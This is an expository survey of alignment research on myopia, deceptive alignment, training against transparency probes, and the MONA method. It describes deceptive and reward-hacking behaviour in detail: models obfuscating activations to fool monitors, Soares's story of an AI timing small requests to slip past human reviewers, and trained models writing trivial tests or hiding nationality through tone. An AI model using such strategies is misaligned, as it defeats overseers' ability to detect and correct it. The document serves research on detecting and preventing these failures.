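The phrase "how best to answer" needs a standard. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) takes one from Christiano's work on amplification. A person who has to answer a hard question may put smaller questions to other people, who may do the same, and so on. For example, a question about a city's flood defences might branch into questions about rainfall, concrete and budgets. Christiano calls this arrangement HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH". The definition refers to itself because each person consulted is at the top of the same kind of tree.

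Nobody could assemble such a tree, but a training method called imitative amplification approximates it. A human answers questions with the help of the model M, and M learns to imitate the pair's answers. The pair is the amplified overseer Amp(M) of the 2019 scheme. The improved M then helps the human give better answers, which M learns to imitate in turn. With unlimited data, model size and training time, the process would converge on HCH. Hubinger hoped that HCH could be made safe, because the tree contains only people and its designers can choose those people and their instructions. It is unclear how capable it would be. A tree of people can solve a problem if someone can divide it into easier parts, but may fail on problems that require sudden insight.

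On this account, a myopic model answers a question by working out what HCH would answer. It chooses its output by how closely it matches that fixed standard, whereas a non-myopic model chooses its output by the consequences. Myopia in this sense doesn't limit how far ahead an answer can look. Asked for a fifty-year plan for the flood defences, a myopic model would give the plan HCH would give, and would not word it to gain something for itself later.

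### The path argument

In a research agenda from about 2020, Hubinger proposed a plan based on myopia that is usually called acceptability verification. The overseer checks that the model is myopic instead of looking for deception, because a model must stop being myopic before it can deceive.

1. Training starts from a model that is myopic and not deceptive.
2. A myopic model has nothing to gain from behaving well now and defecting later, so it cannot be deceptively aligned.
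3. Training changes the model gradually, so on any route from a myopic model to a deceptive one there is a stretch where the model has stopped being myopic and has not yet begun to deceive.
4. In that stretch the model is not trying to hide anything. The overseer can see that myopia has gone, and its penalty pushes the model back.
5. Training therefore never arrives at a deceptive model, and the overseer never has to see through one.

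The agenda stated this more exactly by asking three yes-or-no questions about any model: whether it is free of the failure that the developers fear (here deception), whether it has the property, and whether the overseer thinks it has the property. The agenda required that every model with the property be non-deceptive, and that every non-deceptive model the overseer approves have the property. These requirements do not restrict the overseer's verdicts on deceptive models. Five of the eight possible combinations of answers satisfy both requirements.

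| Deceptive? | Myopic? | Overseer approves? | Where the model stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Yes | Where training should stay |
| No | Yes | No | Buffer: a good model that the overseer rejects |
| No | No | No | Buffer: harmless so far, and rejected |
| Yes | No | No | Danger: a deceiver that the overseer has caught |
| Yes | No | Yes | Danger: a deceiver that has passed |

Hubinger insisted that a deceptive model is a danger even when the overseer has caught it. The penalty rewards whatever change most improves the overseer's opinion of the model, and for a model that deceives clumsily, that change is quite likely to be better deception. The developers would see a warning appear and then go away, just as they would if training had fixed the problem.

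The argument assumes that training changes a model gradually enough that no single step carries it across the buffer. Small changes in the parameters usually make small changes in how a model works, but this isn't guaranteed. If the overseer checks only every N steps, the buffer has to be at least N steps wide, and very large models may learn a great deal in rather few steps. The buffer may also shrink during training. Early on, a newly deceptive model would be bad at deception, and the overseer would have time to react. Later, a more capable model could be good at hiding its deception from the moment it began, so the overseer's early catches would be falsely reassuring.

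Within the buffer, the penalty must move the model back towards myopia rather than further from it. Hubinger recognised that training might overfit the overseer's signal and produce a model that only looks myopic, but he thought this was the easier problem because the model would not be helping to mislead anyone at that point.

A randomly initialised network almost certainly satisfies the first step, because a model has to understand its training process to deceive. Hubinger considered it unlikely that a deceptive subnetwork is present from the start and that training amplifies it. The assumption is much weaker when a developer adds the overseer to a finished language model. Most current experiments do this, and there is some reason to think that these models no longer satisfy the assumption. Researchers at Anthropic, including Hubinger, found signs in written tests that training on human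 feedback makes language models state less myopic preferences.

The last assumption is that transparency tools can detect the property. The property also must not limit models so much that developers won't use it. These demands conflict, because a wider buffer gives the overseer more warning but also rules out more harmless, useful models.

The approach also assumes that the route a model takes through training affects where it ends up. According to *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, early interventions can strongly shape the finished model if path dependence is high. If it is low, training tends to produce much the same model by any route, so early steering is less likely to work. The overseer's penalty would still matter, since it is part of what training minimises. But a deceptive model that passed the check would score as well as a myopic one, and starting in a safe region would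 do little to keep training away from it.

### Whether myopia has the right shape

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who works on why AI systems might seek power, thought that myopia "has the wrong shape". Turner argued that a model deceives because defecting later would give it more power to pursue its objective. The overseer could instead check that the model penalises itself for becoming more able to achieve its objective, since this penalty would remove the incentive to gain power. Turner had already developed a penalty of this sort, for changes in an agent's ability to achieve a range of randomly generated goals. Turner expected checking for such a penalty to reduce capability less than myopia would, but was unsure whether systems built by the model would be restrained in the same way. The researcher David Krueger objected that someone would have to balance the penalty against the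 objective correctly. Turner replied that choosing a cautious balance requires only a lower bound on how much worse a catastrophe is than a reasonable plan.

Hubinger replied that he and Turner had different training schemes in mind. If the model is supposed to learn human values and act on them, myopia would greatly reduce its capability, and Turner's property might well be better. Myopia helps in imitative amplification, where the model is rewarded for predicting what a human will say after consulting the model. A non-myopic model might give a blank answer now to make the human easier to predict later, since it would then only have to predict an unaided human. A myopic model would just match the human as closely as it can, and so get closer to HCH.

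Demski's doubt was that a system that cares only about the next second would still consume all the world's resources in the first half second if that helped it in the other half. The horizon would have to be too short for this to be possible, and nobody knows how short that is. Hubinger did not answer this in the discussion. The later definition, by a fixed standard, avoids the problem, provided that matching the tree's answer really is all the model wants. Such a model has no use for the world's resources, whatever its horizon. A model with a short horizon and a goal out in the world would still be as dangerous as Demski feared, so an overseer would need to check the model's goal and not just its horizon.

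Demski also distrusted the approach of removing a system's motive for causing trouble. It seemed too much like putting an AI in a box, because designers must guess how a system smarter than they are will respond to what they consider an obstacle. Demski preferred giving the system the right goals. Turner thought it was too early to decide, because no one yet understood in detail why catastrophic incentives arise.

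In *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), Hubinger again proposed a model that myopically imitates HCH, and the discussion returned to the question of capability. Eliezer Yudkowsky was the main critic. As one participant reconstructed his argument, some problems inherently require reasoning over long periods, the problems that most need solving are probably of this kind, and a myopic system cannot solve them. If an assembly of myopic parts produces far-reaching plans, then either the parts were not myopic or the assembly is not.

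Hubinger accepted the point about assemblies but said that it didn't apply to the proposal, which involves only one model. The tree exists only in the description of what that model imitates. Replacing "imitate HCH" with "imitate Evan" would leave the same difficulties in understanding myopia. This answers the argument about parts and wholes, but it does less to answer another commenter's worry that reasoning about consequences is already very close to malign strategy, so that a model which does the first without the second would be an unnatural thing for training to find. A model that imitates a person who plans has to do something like planning, and it differs from a planner with its own aims only in how it uses the result.

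### Short-term preferences

Wei Dai, who had written a lot about the difficulties of Christiano's approach, asked Hubinger to define short-term preferences and to describe a verifiable mechanism by which a model could learn only those preferences or distinguish them from long-term ones. He also asked why serving people's own understanding of their short-term preferences would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

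Dai's examples show why the last is hard. A person's short-term preferences may not reliably cover gaining resources or staying in control. A person may not recognise a valuable resource, and so have no short-term preference for getting it. They may also change their mind after hearing an argument from their own AI, and lose control without noticing. Other people's AIs might meanwhile use a superhuman understanding of which short-term steps lead to long-term goals, and an AI limited to its user's understanding would fall behind them.

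Hubinger clarified some terms for Dai but did not answer these three questions. They are a strong objection to choosing act-based corrigibility as the property to verify, because an overseer can't look for a distinction that nobody has drawn. Myopia with a fixed standard avoids the first two, since the standard is a predicted answer and the model doesn't have to sort anyone's preferences. The third still applies in another form, because the people in the tree may also fail to see what matters.

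### Myopic models that deceive

Hubinger ended his reply to Turner by warning that, without a guarantee of myopia, a capable model might be deceptively myopic. It would have long-term aims but behave myopically because it had learned that its overseer wanted myopia. The path argument implies that such a model should never arise, so if one did, one of the argument's assumptions would already have failed.

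A model that really is myopic raises a stranger difficulty, which *Open Problems with Myopia* (Mark Xu and Hubinger, 2021) studies with a game. In each episode, an agent may press a button that gives it a reward of 1 now but takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. The agents are myopic, meaning they care only about their own episode, so they should all press. An agent that refrains gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive model does.

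A myopic agent may still refrain from pressing. It may reason that the agent before it was built the same way and thinks as it does. If it presses, its predecessor surely pressed too, and its total is 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, its predecessor also refrained, and its total is 0. Refraining is better by 9, even though the agent gives no weight to the future. Treating one's own choice as evidence of what similar agents choose is called superrationality.

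Uncertainty about when one exists has the same effect. In a version of the game where pressing takes 10 from every agent after step 1,000, an agent that doesn't know its step will refrain if it thinks there is more than a 10% chance that it comes after step 1,000. Its expected loss then exceeds the reward of 1. Similarly, a model unsure whether it is in training or deployment might behave deceptively out of purely myopic self-interest.

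Knowing that a model is myopic also doesn't tell us which goal it pursues. It could myopically pursue "do not press the button" or "do well at gradient descent", and the second goal would make it play along in training. For any sequence of actions, some myopic goal would produce it. Xu and Hubinger did not expect this to matter much in practice, because "do well at gradient descent" is a more complicated goal than most that training might teach, and they saw no way for training to reach it gradually while performance kept improving.

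For the other cases they suggested a deliberately "dumb" decision theory. The agent would always defect against copies of itself, never wonder which time step it is in, and never turn itself into another kind of agent or build one. Causal decision theory, in which an agent counts only what its action causes, meets several of these requirements. It fails the last because an agent using it can see that other kinds of agent do better, which gives it a reason to rewrite itself. One commenter thought that making an AI reason like this would probably be about as hard as aligning it. Another later argued that ordinary reinforcement learning already pushes reward-seeking models to defect against their copies, if the training includes such games. This commenter still worried that a model might be mistaken about its own situation, or that long-term values might prevail once it had thought for long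 enough.

These cases challenge the second step of the path argument. If a myopic model can have reasons to deceive, then a model can deceive without first losing the property that the overseer checks. Xu and Hubinger concluded that myopia was not yet fully understood. The overseer would have to verify what the model cares about and also how it reasons about copies of itself and its own place in time.

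### From the property to the tools

Hubinger stopped work on the agenda, and had changed emphasis by the time it was published in July 2022. In 2019 the open question was which property to check. In *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, Hubinger (2022) called finding a good training target the easier part, and wrote that some descriptions of models, including an imitator of HCH, already seemed quite safe. The harder part was the tools, which Hubinger thought were the least replaceable requirement and the least likely to be met by default. Hubinger kept the idea of checking for a precursor, with a short planning horizon as the example, but cautioned that a short horizon may not be enough, since a model might cooperate with later versions of itself.

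Hubinger also became less sure how much the result of training depends on the path it takes. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022) starts by acknowledging that nobody understands very well which models training tends to find, and it considers high and low path dependence separately. The agenda had mainly assumed high path dependence. At Anthropic, Hubinger then began building and studying models with known faults. The AXRP interview *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2024) covers two such projects, "Sleeper Agents" and "Sycophancy to Subterfuge", which examine how misalignment arises and whether training can remove it.

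The tech tree helps judge how close the tools are. It separates best-case transparency, the ability to understand some part of a model, from worst-case transparency, the ability to tell whether something exists anywhere in the model. Finding that a component predicts the next word in a list takes only best-case transparency. Establishing myopia takes worst-case transparency, because it means showing that no part of the model plans for what happens after its answer. The path argument needs tools that can establish worst-case facts about non-deceptive models and that stay accurate when training optimises against them. Hubinger wrote that such tools would put solving alignment "solidly within reach", but judged in 2022 that progress even on their best-case version was "essentially nonexistent".

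Researchers have since made early progress on the best-case version. The refitted harmfulness probes of 2026 stayed useful under the pressure of training and substantially reduced harmful compliance. The closest work to reading a model's goals is the probe in *Telling FIBS*, which caught most of one model's lies about a goal that the researchers had planted. The probe detected that the model was lying, but an overseer checking for myopia would need to know the model's goal before the model had any reason to lie.

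No published experiment appears to have trained a model against a detector of myopia or corrigibility. The probes used in training have targeted toxicity, harmful content, deception, false claims and illegitimate shortcuts. All of these show up in individual responses, so researchers can label examples and fit a probe to them. A myopic model and one scheming towards a long-term goal may write the same response, so labels based on the text would not distinguish them. Researchers could get labels by training some models to be myopic and others not, as in the work on models with known faults, but they would first have to confirm that the training had produced the intended cognition.

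Even with good labels, a probe might not distinguish a myopic model from a non-myopic one, because it shows only that information is present in a model's activations. A myopic imitator of a far-sighted person must represent the future consequences that the person would weigh, and so must a model that weighs them for itself. The two models differ in whether they use those predictions to choose an output for its consequences. To detect that difference, a tool would have to trace how one part of the computation uses another. A linear classifier on one layer does not measure this relationship, which Hubinger's stop gradient describes.

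## The objection that the model will learn to hide instead

Even a tool that could identify a model's goals might stop working once its readings became part of the training. A commenter on the 2019 proposal raised this as a case of Goodhart's law. If a training procedure would produce an unsafe model, adding the overseer's judgement to the loss trains the model to appear acceptable to the overseer. This succeeds if the model actually becomes acceptable. Otherwise it only makes the model's faults harder to detect, which the commenter thought was essentially training the model to be deceptively aligned.

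Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns but answered, as in the path argument, that the check has to work only until the model becomes deceptive. Until then the danger is overfitting, much as a model can overfit its training data by memorising the answers.

### Inspecting at intervals or training on the result

Two of the eleven proposals in Hubinger's 2020 overview train a model M by imitative amplification and have the amplified overseer, Amp(M), look for deception or other catastrophic behaviour in M. They differ only in what they do with Amp(M)'s findings. Under "intermittent oversight", M trains on imitation alone for a while, and then Amp(M) inspects it. If something is wrong, the developers fix it or try another approach. Under relaxed adversarial training, M trains on the inspection results throughout.

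Inspecting at intervals may catch deception too late. M could become deceptive between two inspections and begin to obfuscate its thinking, and the overseer would then have to examine a model that is working against it. Training on the inspection results supplies a steady gradient away from deception, which might prevent it from arising. But that gradient favours any change that satisfies the overseer, so training could also produce an obfuscated model that passes without having the property the overseer is checking for.

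Under intermittent oversight, the overseer is guaranteed to be at least as capable as the targets M has learned to imitate, because it inspects M each time the target changes. M could still become more capable than those targets by finding a more compact way to do what they do, and Hubinger thought it would have to if the method was to be practical. Even an overseer more capable than M could miss deception if hiding it turns out to be easier than finding it.

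If ordinary training doesn't produce models transparent enough to inspect, models may never pass the intermittent check, and the developers will have nothing to deploy. Training on the check makes a pass more likely but takes more of the overseer's time. A higher pass rate helps only if models pass by becoming safer and easier to understand, and Hubinger left open whether the training would make them more or less transparent.

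Hubinger was more worried about a variant in which M learns to win the overseer's approval instead of imitating the overseer. Training for approval directly rewards M for fooling the human, so M may hide how it won the approval, and may obfuscate its internals if the human inspects those too. But a model that learns to give people useful information could also make Amp(M) a better overseer.

Developers could also wait until training is over to inspect the model. If the tools revealed a problem, they would throw the model away and start again. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, compares this to a mulligan, a free second shot in golf. Hubinger thought this could well catch a model that had learned the wrong goal and was not hiding it, but doubted it would catch a deceptive one.

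### How a reading can fall while the behaviour stays the same

A toy example shows what overfitting a check could look like inside a model. Suppose the model's internal state is just two numbers, a and b, and the amount of bad behaviour it produces is 0.6a + 0.8b. A probe reads only a. It looked very accurate on the examples used to fit it because b was always close to zero in them. If the model moves from the state (1, 0) to (0, 0.75), the probe's reading falls from 1 to 0, but the amount of bad behaviour stays at 0.6.

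Whether training makes that move depends on what else it rewards. If nothing rewards the bad behaviour, a penalty on the reading reduces a to zero and leaves b unchanged. The state becomes (0, 0) and the bad behaviour disappears.

Now suppose the bad behaviour earns reward, as overwriting the tests did in the coding example. Let each unit of it earn 1 and each unit of the probe's reading cost λ, so that training maximises

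0.6a + 0.8b − λa

Gradient ascent changes a in proportion to 0.6 − λ and b in proportion to 0.8. The penalty has no effect on b, which rises however large λ is. With λ = 1, a falls by 0.4 for every 0.8 that b rises, so the bad behaviour increases by 0.4 even though the reading falls.

A larger penalty looks better for a while. With λ = 2, steps of a tenth of the gradient, and a floor of zero for both numbers, each step from (1, 0) lowers a by 0.14 and raises b by 0.08. After seven steps the probe reads 0.02 and the bad behaviour has dropped from 0.6 to 0.46, so developers who stopped there would conclude that the penalty was working. After ten steps the probe reads 0, but b has reached 0.8 and the bad behaviour is 0.64, worse than at the start.

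So lowering the reading reliably lowers the behaviour only under certain conditions. The rest of the training may not reward the behaviour, the probe may cover every route to it, as a probe that read 0.6a + 0.8b would, or the other routes may lose more reward than they gain. If the model needs b for honest work, and each unit of b used for cheating reduces reward elsewhere by more than 0.8, b stays at zero and the penalty works as intended. A KL penalty can have a similar effect by discouraging large departures from the original model.

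A layer in a real model has thousands of numbers, and a linear probe reads only one weighted sum of them, so the model has plenty of other ways to encode what the probe is meant to detect. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* argues for more openness to training on proxies for good behaviour, but accepts that such training also partly optimises for hidden misbehaviour. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (2024) and *RL-Obfuscation* (2025) found that language models can behave badly while monitors of their activations show nothing unusual, though some monitor designs hold up better than others. *The Obfuscation Atlas* (Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2026) lists continued honesty as another possible outcome of training against a deception detector.

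Hubinger calls a tool without this weakness "robust-to-training". In an example from *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, a tool indicates that a model cares about gold coins, and the developers penalise that reading. The model stops caring about gold coins if the tool is robust, but otherwise the reading may vanish while the model cares as much as ever. Hubinger thought the best defence would be to understand gradient descent's changes to the model as they happen, because developers could then see whether a change had made the model easier to understand or had exploited a flaw in the tool.

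Hubinger also suggested a small experiment with copying heads, which are components of language models that repeat material from earlier in the text. Researchers have a numerical measure for recognising these heads. They could train a small model so that all its heads count as copying heads by that measure, then check whether the model really relies on copying or has learned other operations that also score as copying.

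### Rejecting models that fail

A check that training can defeat may still be useful for choosing among finished models. Suppose developers have 100 candidate models, 10 of them misaligned, and that 95% of the sound models and 20% of the misaligned ones pass the check. On average, 85.5 sound models and 2 misaligned ones pass, so 2.3% of the passing models are misaligned. If the developers instead train against the check, and this raises the pass rate of misaligned models to 80%, then 8 misaligned models pass and make up 8.6% of those passing. Without any check, 10% of the models would be misaligned, so passing is now very weak evidence that a model is sound.

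Matt MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, argues that using a test to reject models differs in kind from training models to pass it. In his example, 90% of the available ideas for training a model would produce a misaligned one, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If developers discard every model that fails and try another idea at random, they end up with an aligned model 50% of the time, by Bayes' rule. MacDermott then supposes that each misaligned model that fails the test needs only a tiny change in its parameters to pass. Developers who add the test to the loss probably get an aligned model only 10% of the time, because training makes only that tiny change. Unlike the 50%, the 10% is an intuition, as MacDermott says, because nobody can be sure how the extra term would alter training.

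He compares this to two people who each want to give £1,000,000 to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers, asks them to translate "I want a million pounds" into French, and pays the first who can. Bob puts up a poster saying that he is round the corner and will give the money to anyone who can say the sentence in French. The first person to pass the poster looks up the translation, so Bob pays someone who is no more likely than anyone else to speak French.

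Selection works less well if few candidates are sound. If 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass the test, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned. A commenter also doubted that the ideas would succeed or fail independently. Most of them may work if alignment is easy and almost none may work if it is hard, so testing helps mainly when the difficulty is in between. MacDermott agreed, although he thought some ideas would fail even if alignment were easy.

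Developers also usually use the scores of earlier attempts to decide what to try next, and choose the highest-scoring model instead of the first one that passes. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the score as the true goal G plus an error ξ, and examines how well the models above a cutoff do on G as the cutoff rises. If extreme values of G are more common than extreme errors, raising the cutoff keeps improving results on G. As extreme errors become relatively more common, raising it stops helping and may eventually select worse models, because the top scores go to the models that the measure misjudges most.

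*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) finds that the outcome can also hinge on how the goal and the error depend on each other. It suggests combining several measures of the same goal so that their errors partly cancel. MacDermott similarly thinks that a few decent, independent detectors could be as good as one very good one. In practice, developers can't observe the goal or the error directly, so it is hard to know in advance how strongly they can safely select on a transparency tool's results.

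A reply to MacDermott, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training against a check may also change how many models are misaligned in the first place. Bayes' rule for a model that passes is

odds of being aligned, given a pass = (pass rate of aligned models ÷ pass rate of misaligned models) × odds of being aligned before the check

In the example with 100 candidates, training against the check made misaligned models four times as likely to pass. If the training also cut the odds of misalignment to a quarter, from 1 model in 10 to about 1 in 37, a passing model would be as trustworthy as before. If it cut them further, training against the check would be the better choice, even though the check had become much less informative.

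The reply also disputes MacDermott's inference from closeness. Even if every failing misaligned model is a short step from a passing one, training may not move the model there. If the rest of the loss is 10 units lower for the failing version, an extra incentive of 1 unit to pass will change little. The same is true of the toy example, where the model won't use b if doing so raises the loss enough.

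Timing may matter as much as the strength of the penalty. Early in training, a model may be unable to fake a check, and its values may still be easy to shape. A more capable model with settled values might learn to fake it. Some checks also do harm whenever developers train on them. For example, a penalty for admitting mistakes would fall hardest on a mostly aligned model that honestly reports its mistakes, while a misaligned model could avoid the penalty by never confessing. Budgets also limit how many failed training runs a company can discard. A company might discard several at $10 billion each before giving up on the method, but one that can afford only a single run most needs a good chance of success the first time.

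### Barnett's weakest link

All of this assumes that gradient descent does the hiding. In 2019 Matthew Barnett considered a deceptive model that hides deliberately, and argued that transparency tools would be the weakest link in catching it. He pictured an overseer that can't understand a network's parameters directly, so it judges a description of the network produced by a transparency tool. The description has to be much shorter than the network to explain anything, so the tool must leave things out.

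Barnett's example is an image classifier that recognises cars and has a branch for dim lighting, which makes it more reliable in varied conditions. The model has inferred that it will be deployed at night, and it uses that branch as the signal to stop behaving well. The transparency tool has no information about when the model will be deployed, so it leaves the branch out of its description as a minor detail. The overseer may be as intelligent as the model, but the description lacks the information it needs.

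Barnett argued that a transparency tool good enough never to be exploited would have to be at least as good at spotting deception as the overseer, which would leave the overseer with nothing to do. He said developers might as well train a single deception detector on the whole task, end to end. He compared this with generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another learns to tell them from real ones. If the second network received only a report on odd shadows and bad lighting instead of the images, the first would need to get only the shadows and lighting right. Barnett acknowledged that his alternative would not work with a human overseer, since nobody can train a human end to end.

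Hubinger agreed that there is little hope of exposing a fully deceptive model that is plotting against the tools, so in the path argument the overseer checks for myopia instead. Hubinger thought that anyone who has to decide whether an arbitrary finished model is deceptive has already lost. Barnett thought this was probably false unless the model was much smarter than the overseer, but he accepted that watching the whole of training would probably make the guarantee much stronger.

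Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for the Alignment Newsletter, agreed with Hubinger's main point that the tools only have to stop the model from developing deception, not detect all deception. This could be far easier if deception develops gradually. Shah also asked what data Barnett would use to train the end-to-end detector, and why it should generalise from those examples to the models that matter. This is a serious problem for Barnett's alternative, because researchers lack examples of real, unplanned deceptive alignment.

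Hubinger's reply means that the tools must withstand gradient descent rather than a scheming model. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* argues that gradient descent is easier to withstand, because it moves in small local steps that researchers may learn to follow. A deceptive model can plan, and it might decide to behave well until something very strange happens and only then reconsider, which would require almost no knowledge of the tools. The tech tree also acknowledges that gradient descent acts on the model's internals more directly than the model can, and that training generally uses far more computing power than running the model does.

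### Soares on deception from harmless steps

In 2023 Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attacked Shah's condition that deception comes in gradually. Soares was answering people who hoped simply to train AI systems not to deceive. He accepted the usual worry that training against deceptive thoughts may only make them unreadable, but thought that a deeper problem, which he called "deep deceptiveness", would remain. If deceiving its operators would help an AI achieve its objectives, that is still a fact about the world after training has removed the thoughts that look deceptive, and a system that is good at finding and using helpful facts is liable to come across it.

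Soares illustrated this with a story about an AI that sends instructions to a biology laboratory. Training has given it internal mechanisms that shut down any thought about avoiding human review. The AI notices that long instructions lead to long delays. The delays happen because the operators are reading the instructions, but the AI can't think about that, so it treats the delays as an ordinary technical obstacle.

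The AI's attempts to work around the delays keep stalling, because many of the thoughts involved come too close to the forbidden subject. A general routine for unblocking stuck reasoning then translates the problem into an abstract graph, in which some nodes stand for operators and some weights for how carefully each operator checks. A search of the graph finds that the AI can wait for a particular weekday, send a dozen or so small requests, and then send the long one. The AI has found a way past its reviewers without a thought that its training would have penalised as deceptive, because the mechanisms that suppress such thoughts had never had to work on graphs.

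Soares called the story fanciful and did not expect real systems to fail in this way. He claimed that any set of reasoning methods powerful enough for hard science can combine in many ways, some of which will lead to the benefits of deception. Developers can train a model to avoid openly deceptive thoughts with little loss of ability, but training it not to translate problems or look at them from another angle would cripple it. A detector sensitive enough to flag abstract graphs might also damage the model's ability to play strategy games or route network traffic.

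This matters for the path argument because gradient descent may build up each reasoning method slowly, on problems that have nothing to do with deception. The first deceptive use may then come suddenly, once the methods are mature, without a long period of clumsy deception for an overseer to notice. Soares also concluded that honest behaviour in a weaker model is poor evidence about a stronger one, since the weaker model may just lack the abstract routes to deception.

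Soares saw two ways to avoid this problem. Developers could understand the model's thinking well enough to notice when harmless patterns begin to combine into deception, which would take much more insight than penalising visible deception. Or they could build a system for which deception really would not help, so that correct reasoning about whether to deceive its operators would lead it to decide against it. The second is close to what Hubinger wanted from myopia. Soares's argument is therefore stronger against penalising deception itself than against enforcing a property such as myopia, provided that the property does remove the reason to deceive.

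One commenter thought the outcome depended on what the AI wanted. An AI with a firm desire to be honest would apply its full intelligence to honesty too, and would check whether its own plans might turn out to be deceptive. This commenter doubted that penalties would reliably create such a desire, because penalising an AI for deceiving looks identical, by default, to penalising it for getting caught. Another commenter imagined an aversion that also covered the search for loopholes, with each plan checked from several angles. The AI would not look for workarounds, though it might still find one by accident. This second commenter still worried that a more capable system would represent its plans in ways that had not come up when the aversion was trained.

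Mark Xu, then at ARC, objected that most people who want honest AI hope to train it to report its internal reasoning faithfully, instead of just penalising deception. Soares answered that researchers at major laboratories had proposed penalising deception alone to him as a plan that might work. He expected shallow training in faithful reporting to fail for a similar reason, because a model may understand its own reasoning and still not care about reporting it.

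## Myopia from the design of the reward, without looking inside

Developers can also pursue myopia without reading the model's internals, by changing what the reward counts. The main example is Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed in *MONA* (2025). It targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two steps. Developers usually correct the reward when they notice reward hacking, but they can't do this if they don't recognise the strategy as bad. MONA is meant to prevent such strategies even when nobody can detect them.

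### How the reward works

In a task with several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with its own reward and with every reward that follows. If the task ends at step T, the action at step i scores

r(i) + r(i+1) + … + r(T)

An action that earns nothing now therefore becomes more likely if it leads to a large reward later. Much of the power of reinforcement learning comes from this, but it also teaches a model to prepare the ground for a reward hack. Under MONA, the same action scores only

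r_I(i) + r_A(i)

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action actually leads to. In practice, developers let the model work through the whole task, cut the record into single steps, add the approval to each step's reward, and train on each step as if the task ended there.

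The model can still learn long plans, but only through the overseer's forecasts. In a blog post about the work, also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as replacing foresight from optimisation with foresight from the reward.

One of the test environments shows the difference. A model receives a programming problem and writes ten tests for a solution. A second model scores the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they cover. The first model then writes a program, which is scored by how many of those tests it passes. The test score counts for a tenth as much as the program score.

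Suppose thorough tests score 0.9 and the program passes 70% of them, while trivial tests score 0.8 and the program passes them all. Ignoring some small penalties, thorough tests earn 0.09 + 0.7 = 0.79 under ordinary reinforcement learning and trivial tests earn 0.08 + 1 = 1.08, so training favours trivial tests. Under MONA, the first step earns only 0.09 for thorough tests and 0.08 for trivial ones, so training favours thorough tests.

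### What the models learned

Farquhar and colleagues trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on 649 such problems. It was already good at programming, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, the model wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, every test used the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and the program returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that did sort the list. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned a lower measured reward, but their programs did better on separate, high-quality tests that none of the models had seen.

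The result depended partly on the scoring model. If it had rewarded only correctness, trivial and thorough tests would have scored equally and MONA would not have favoured either. When Filan (2025) raised this in an interview, David Lindner, one of the researchers, said he thought the scoring model had also implicitly rewarded more comprehensive tests. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone, he said. MONA therefore needs an overseer who at least slightly disapproves of the preparation for a hack. Lindner expected people to disapprove, because such preparation usually looks odd.

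In the second environment, a model summarised invented loan applications, then accepted or rejected each one from its summary alone. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer (accept Welsh applicants, reject English ones), while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

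The model given ordinary training scored almost perfectly, yet its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers switched only the nationalities, its score fell sharply, which showed that it was still using nationality. It had learned to convey nationality through tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and switching the nationalities did not affect its score.

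In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's penalty and rewarded the model for mentioning nationality. Ordinary training still produced a model that used nationality without openly mentioning it. The researchers think the model already tended to avoid the subject before this training. If so, a model can learn to hide its reasoning without any penalty for showing it, and keeping a monitor out of the reward does not ensure the monitor will catch everything.

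The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the task when it detects a box going in. Each box earns a reward of 1, so an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push in both and earn 2, minus a small penalty for each move. To calculate approval, the researchers trained a separate agent to push in only one box, and worked out that agent's expected reward after each possible move. That agent would never push in a second box, so blocking the camera earned no extra approval.

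In this environment, the researchers varied how many steps ahead the training looked, from 1 to the full 50. With perfect approval, looking one step ahead produced the intended behaviour. Hacking appeared once training looked far enough ahead to connect blocking the camera with the reward for a second box. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, training had to look further ahead for the agent to manage the task at all, but a safe range remained, which Lindner put at roughly 5 to 15 steps. Making the camera harder to block extended the safe range, because the hack then took more steps. Outside a toy environment, developers don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they would have to guess cautiously.

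### A replication with learned approval

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirmed the contrast from data Google DeepMind had released, without repeating the full training runs. With neural-network agents, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with reward hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time. MONA ended with no hacking and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

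Heath then replaced the near-ideal approval with a more realistic one that a developer might have to learn from examples. One classifier estimated the probability of the intended behaviour and another the probability of hacking, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never hacked, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. These runs lasted between 768 and 3,072 training steps, against about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. Heath acknowledges that an agent that fails at almost everything has little opportunity to hack. The experiment shows that a weak overseer can leave a MONA agent largely incompetent after a short run, but not whether longer training would bring back competence, hacking or both.

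### The cost in performance

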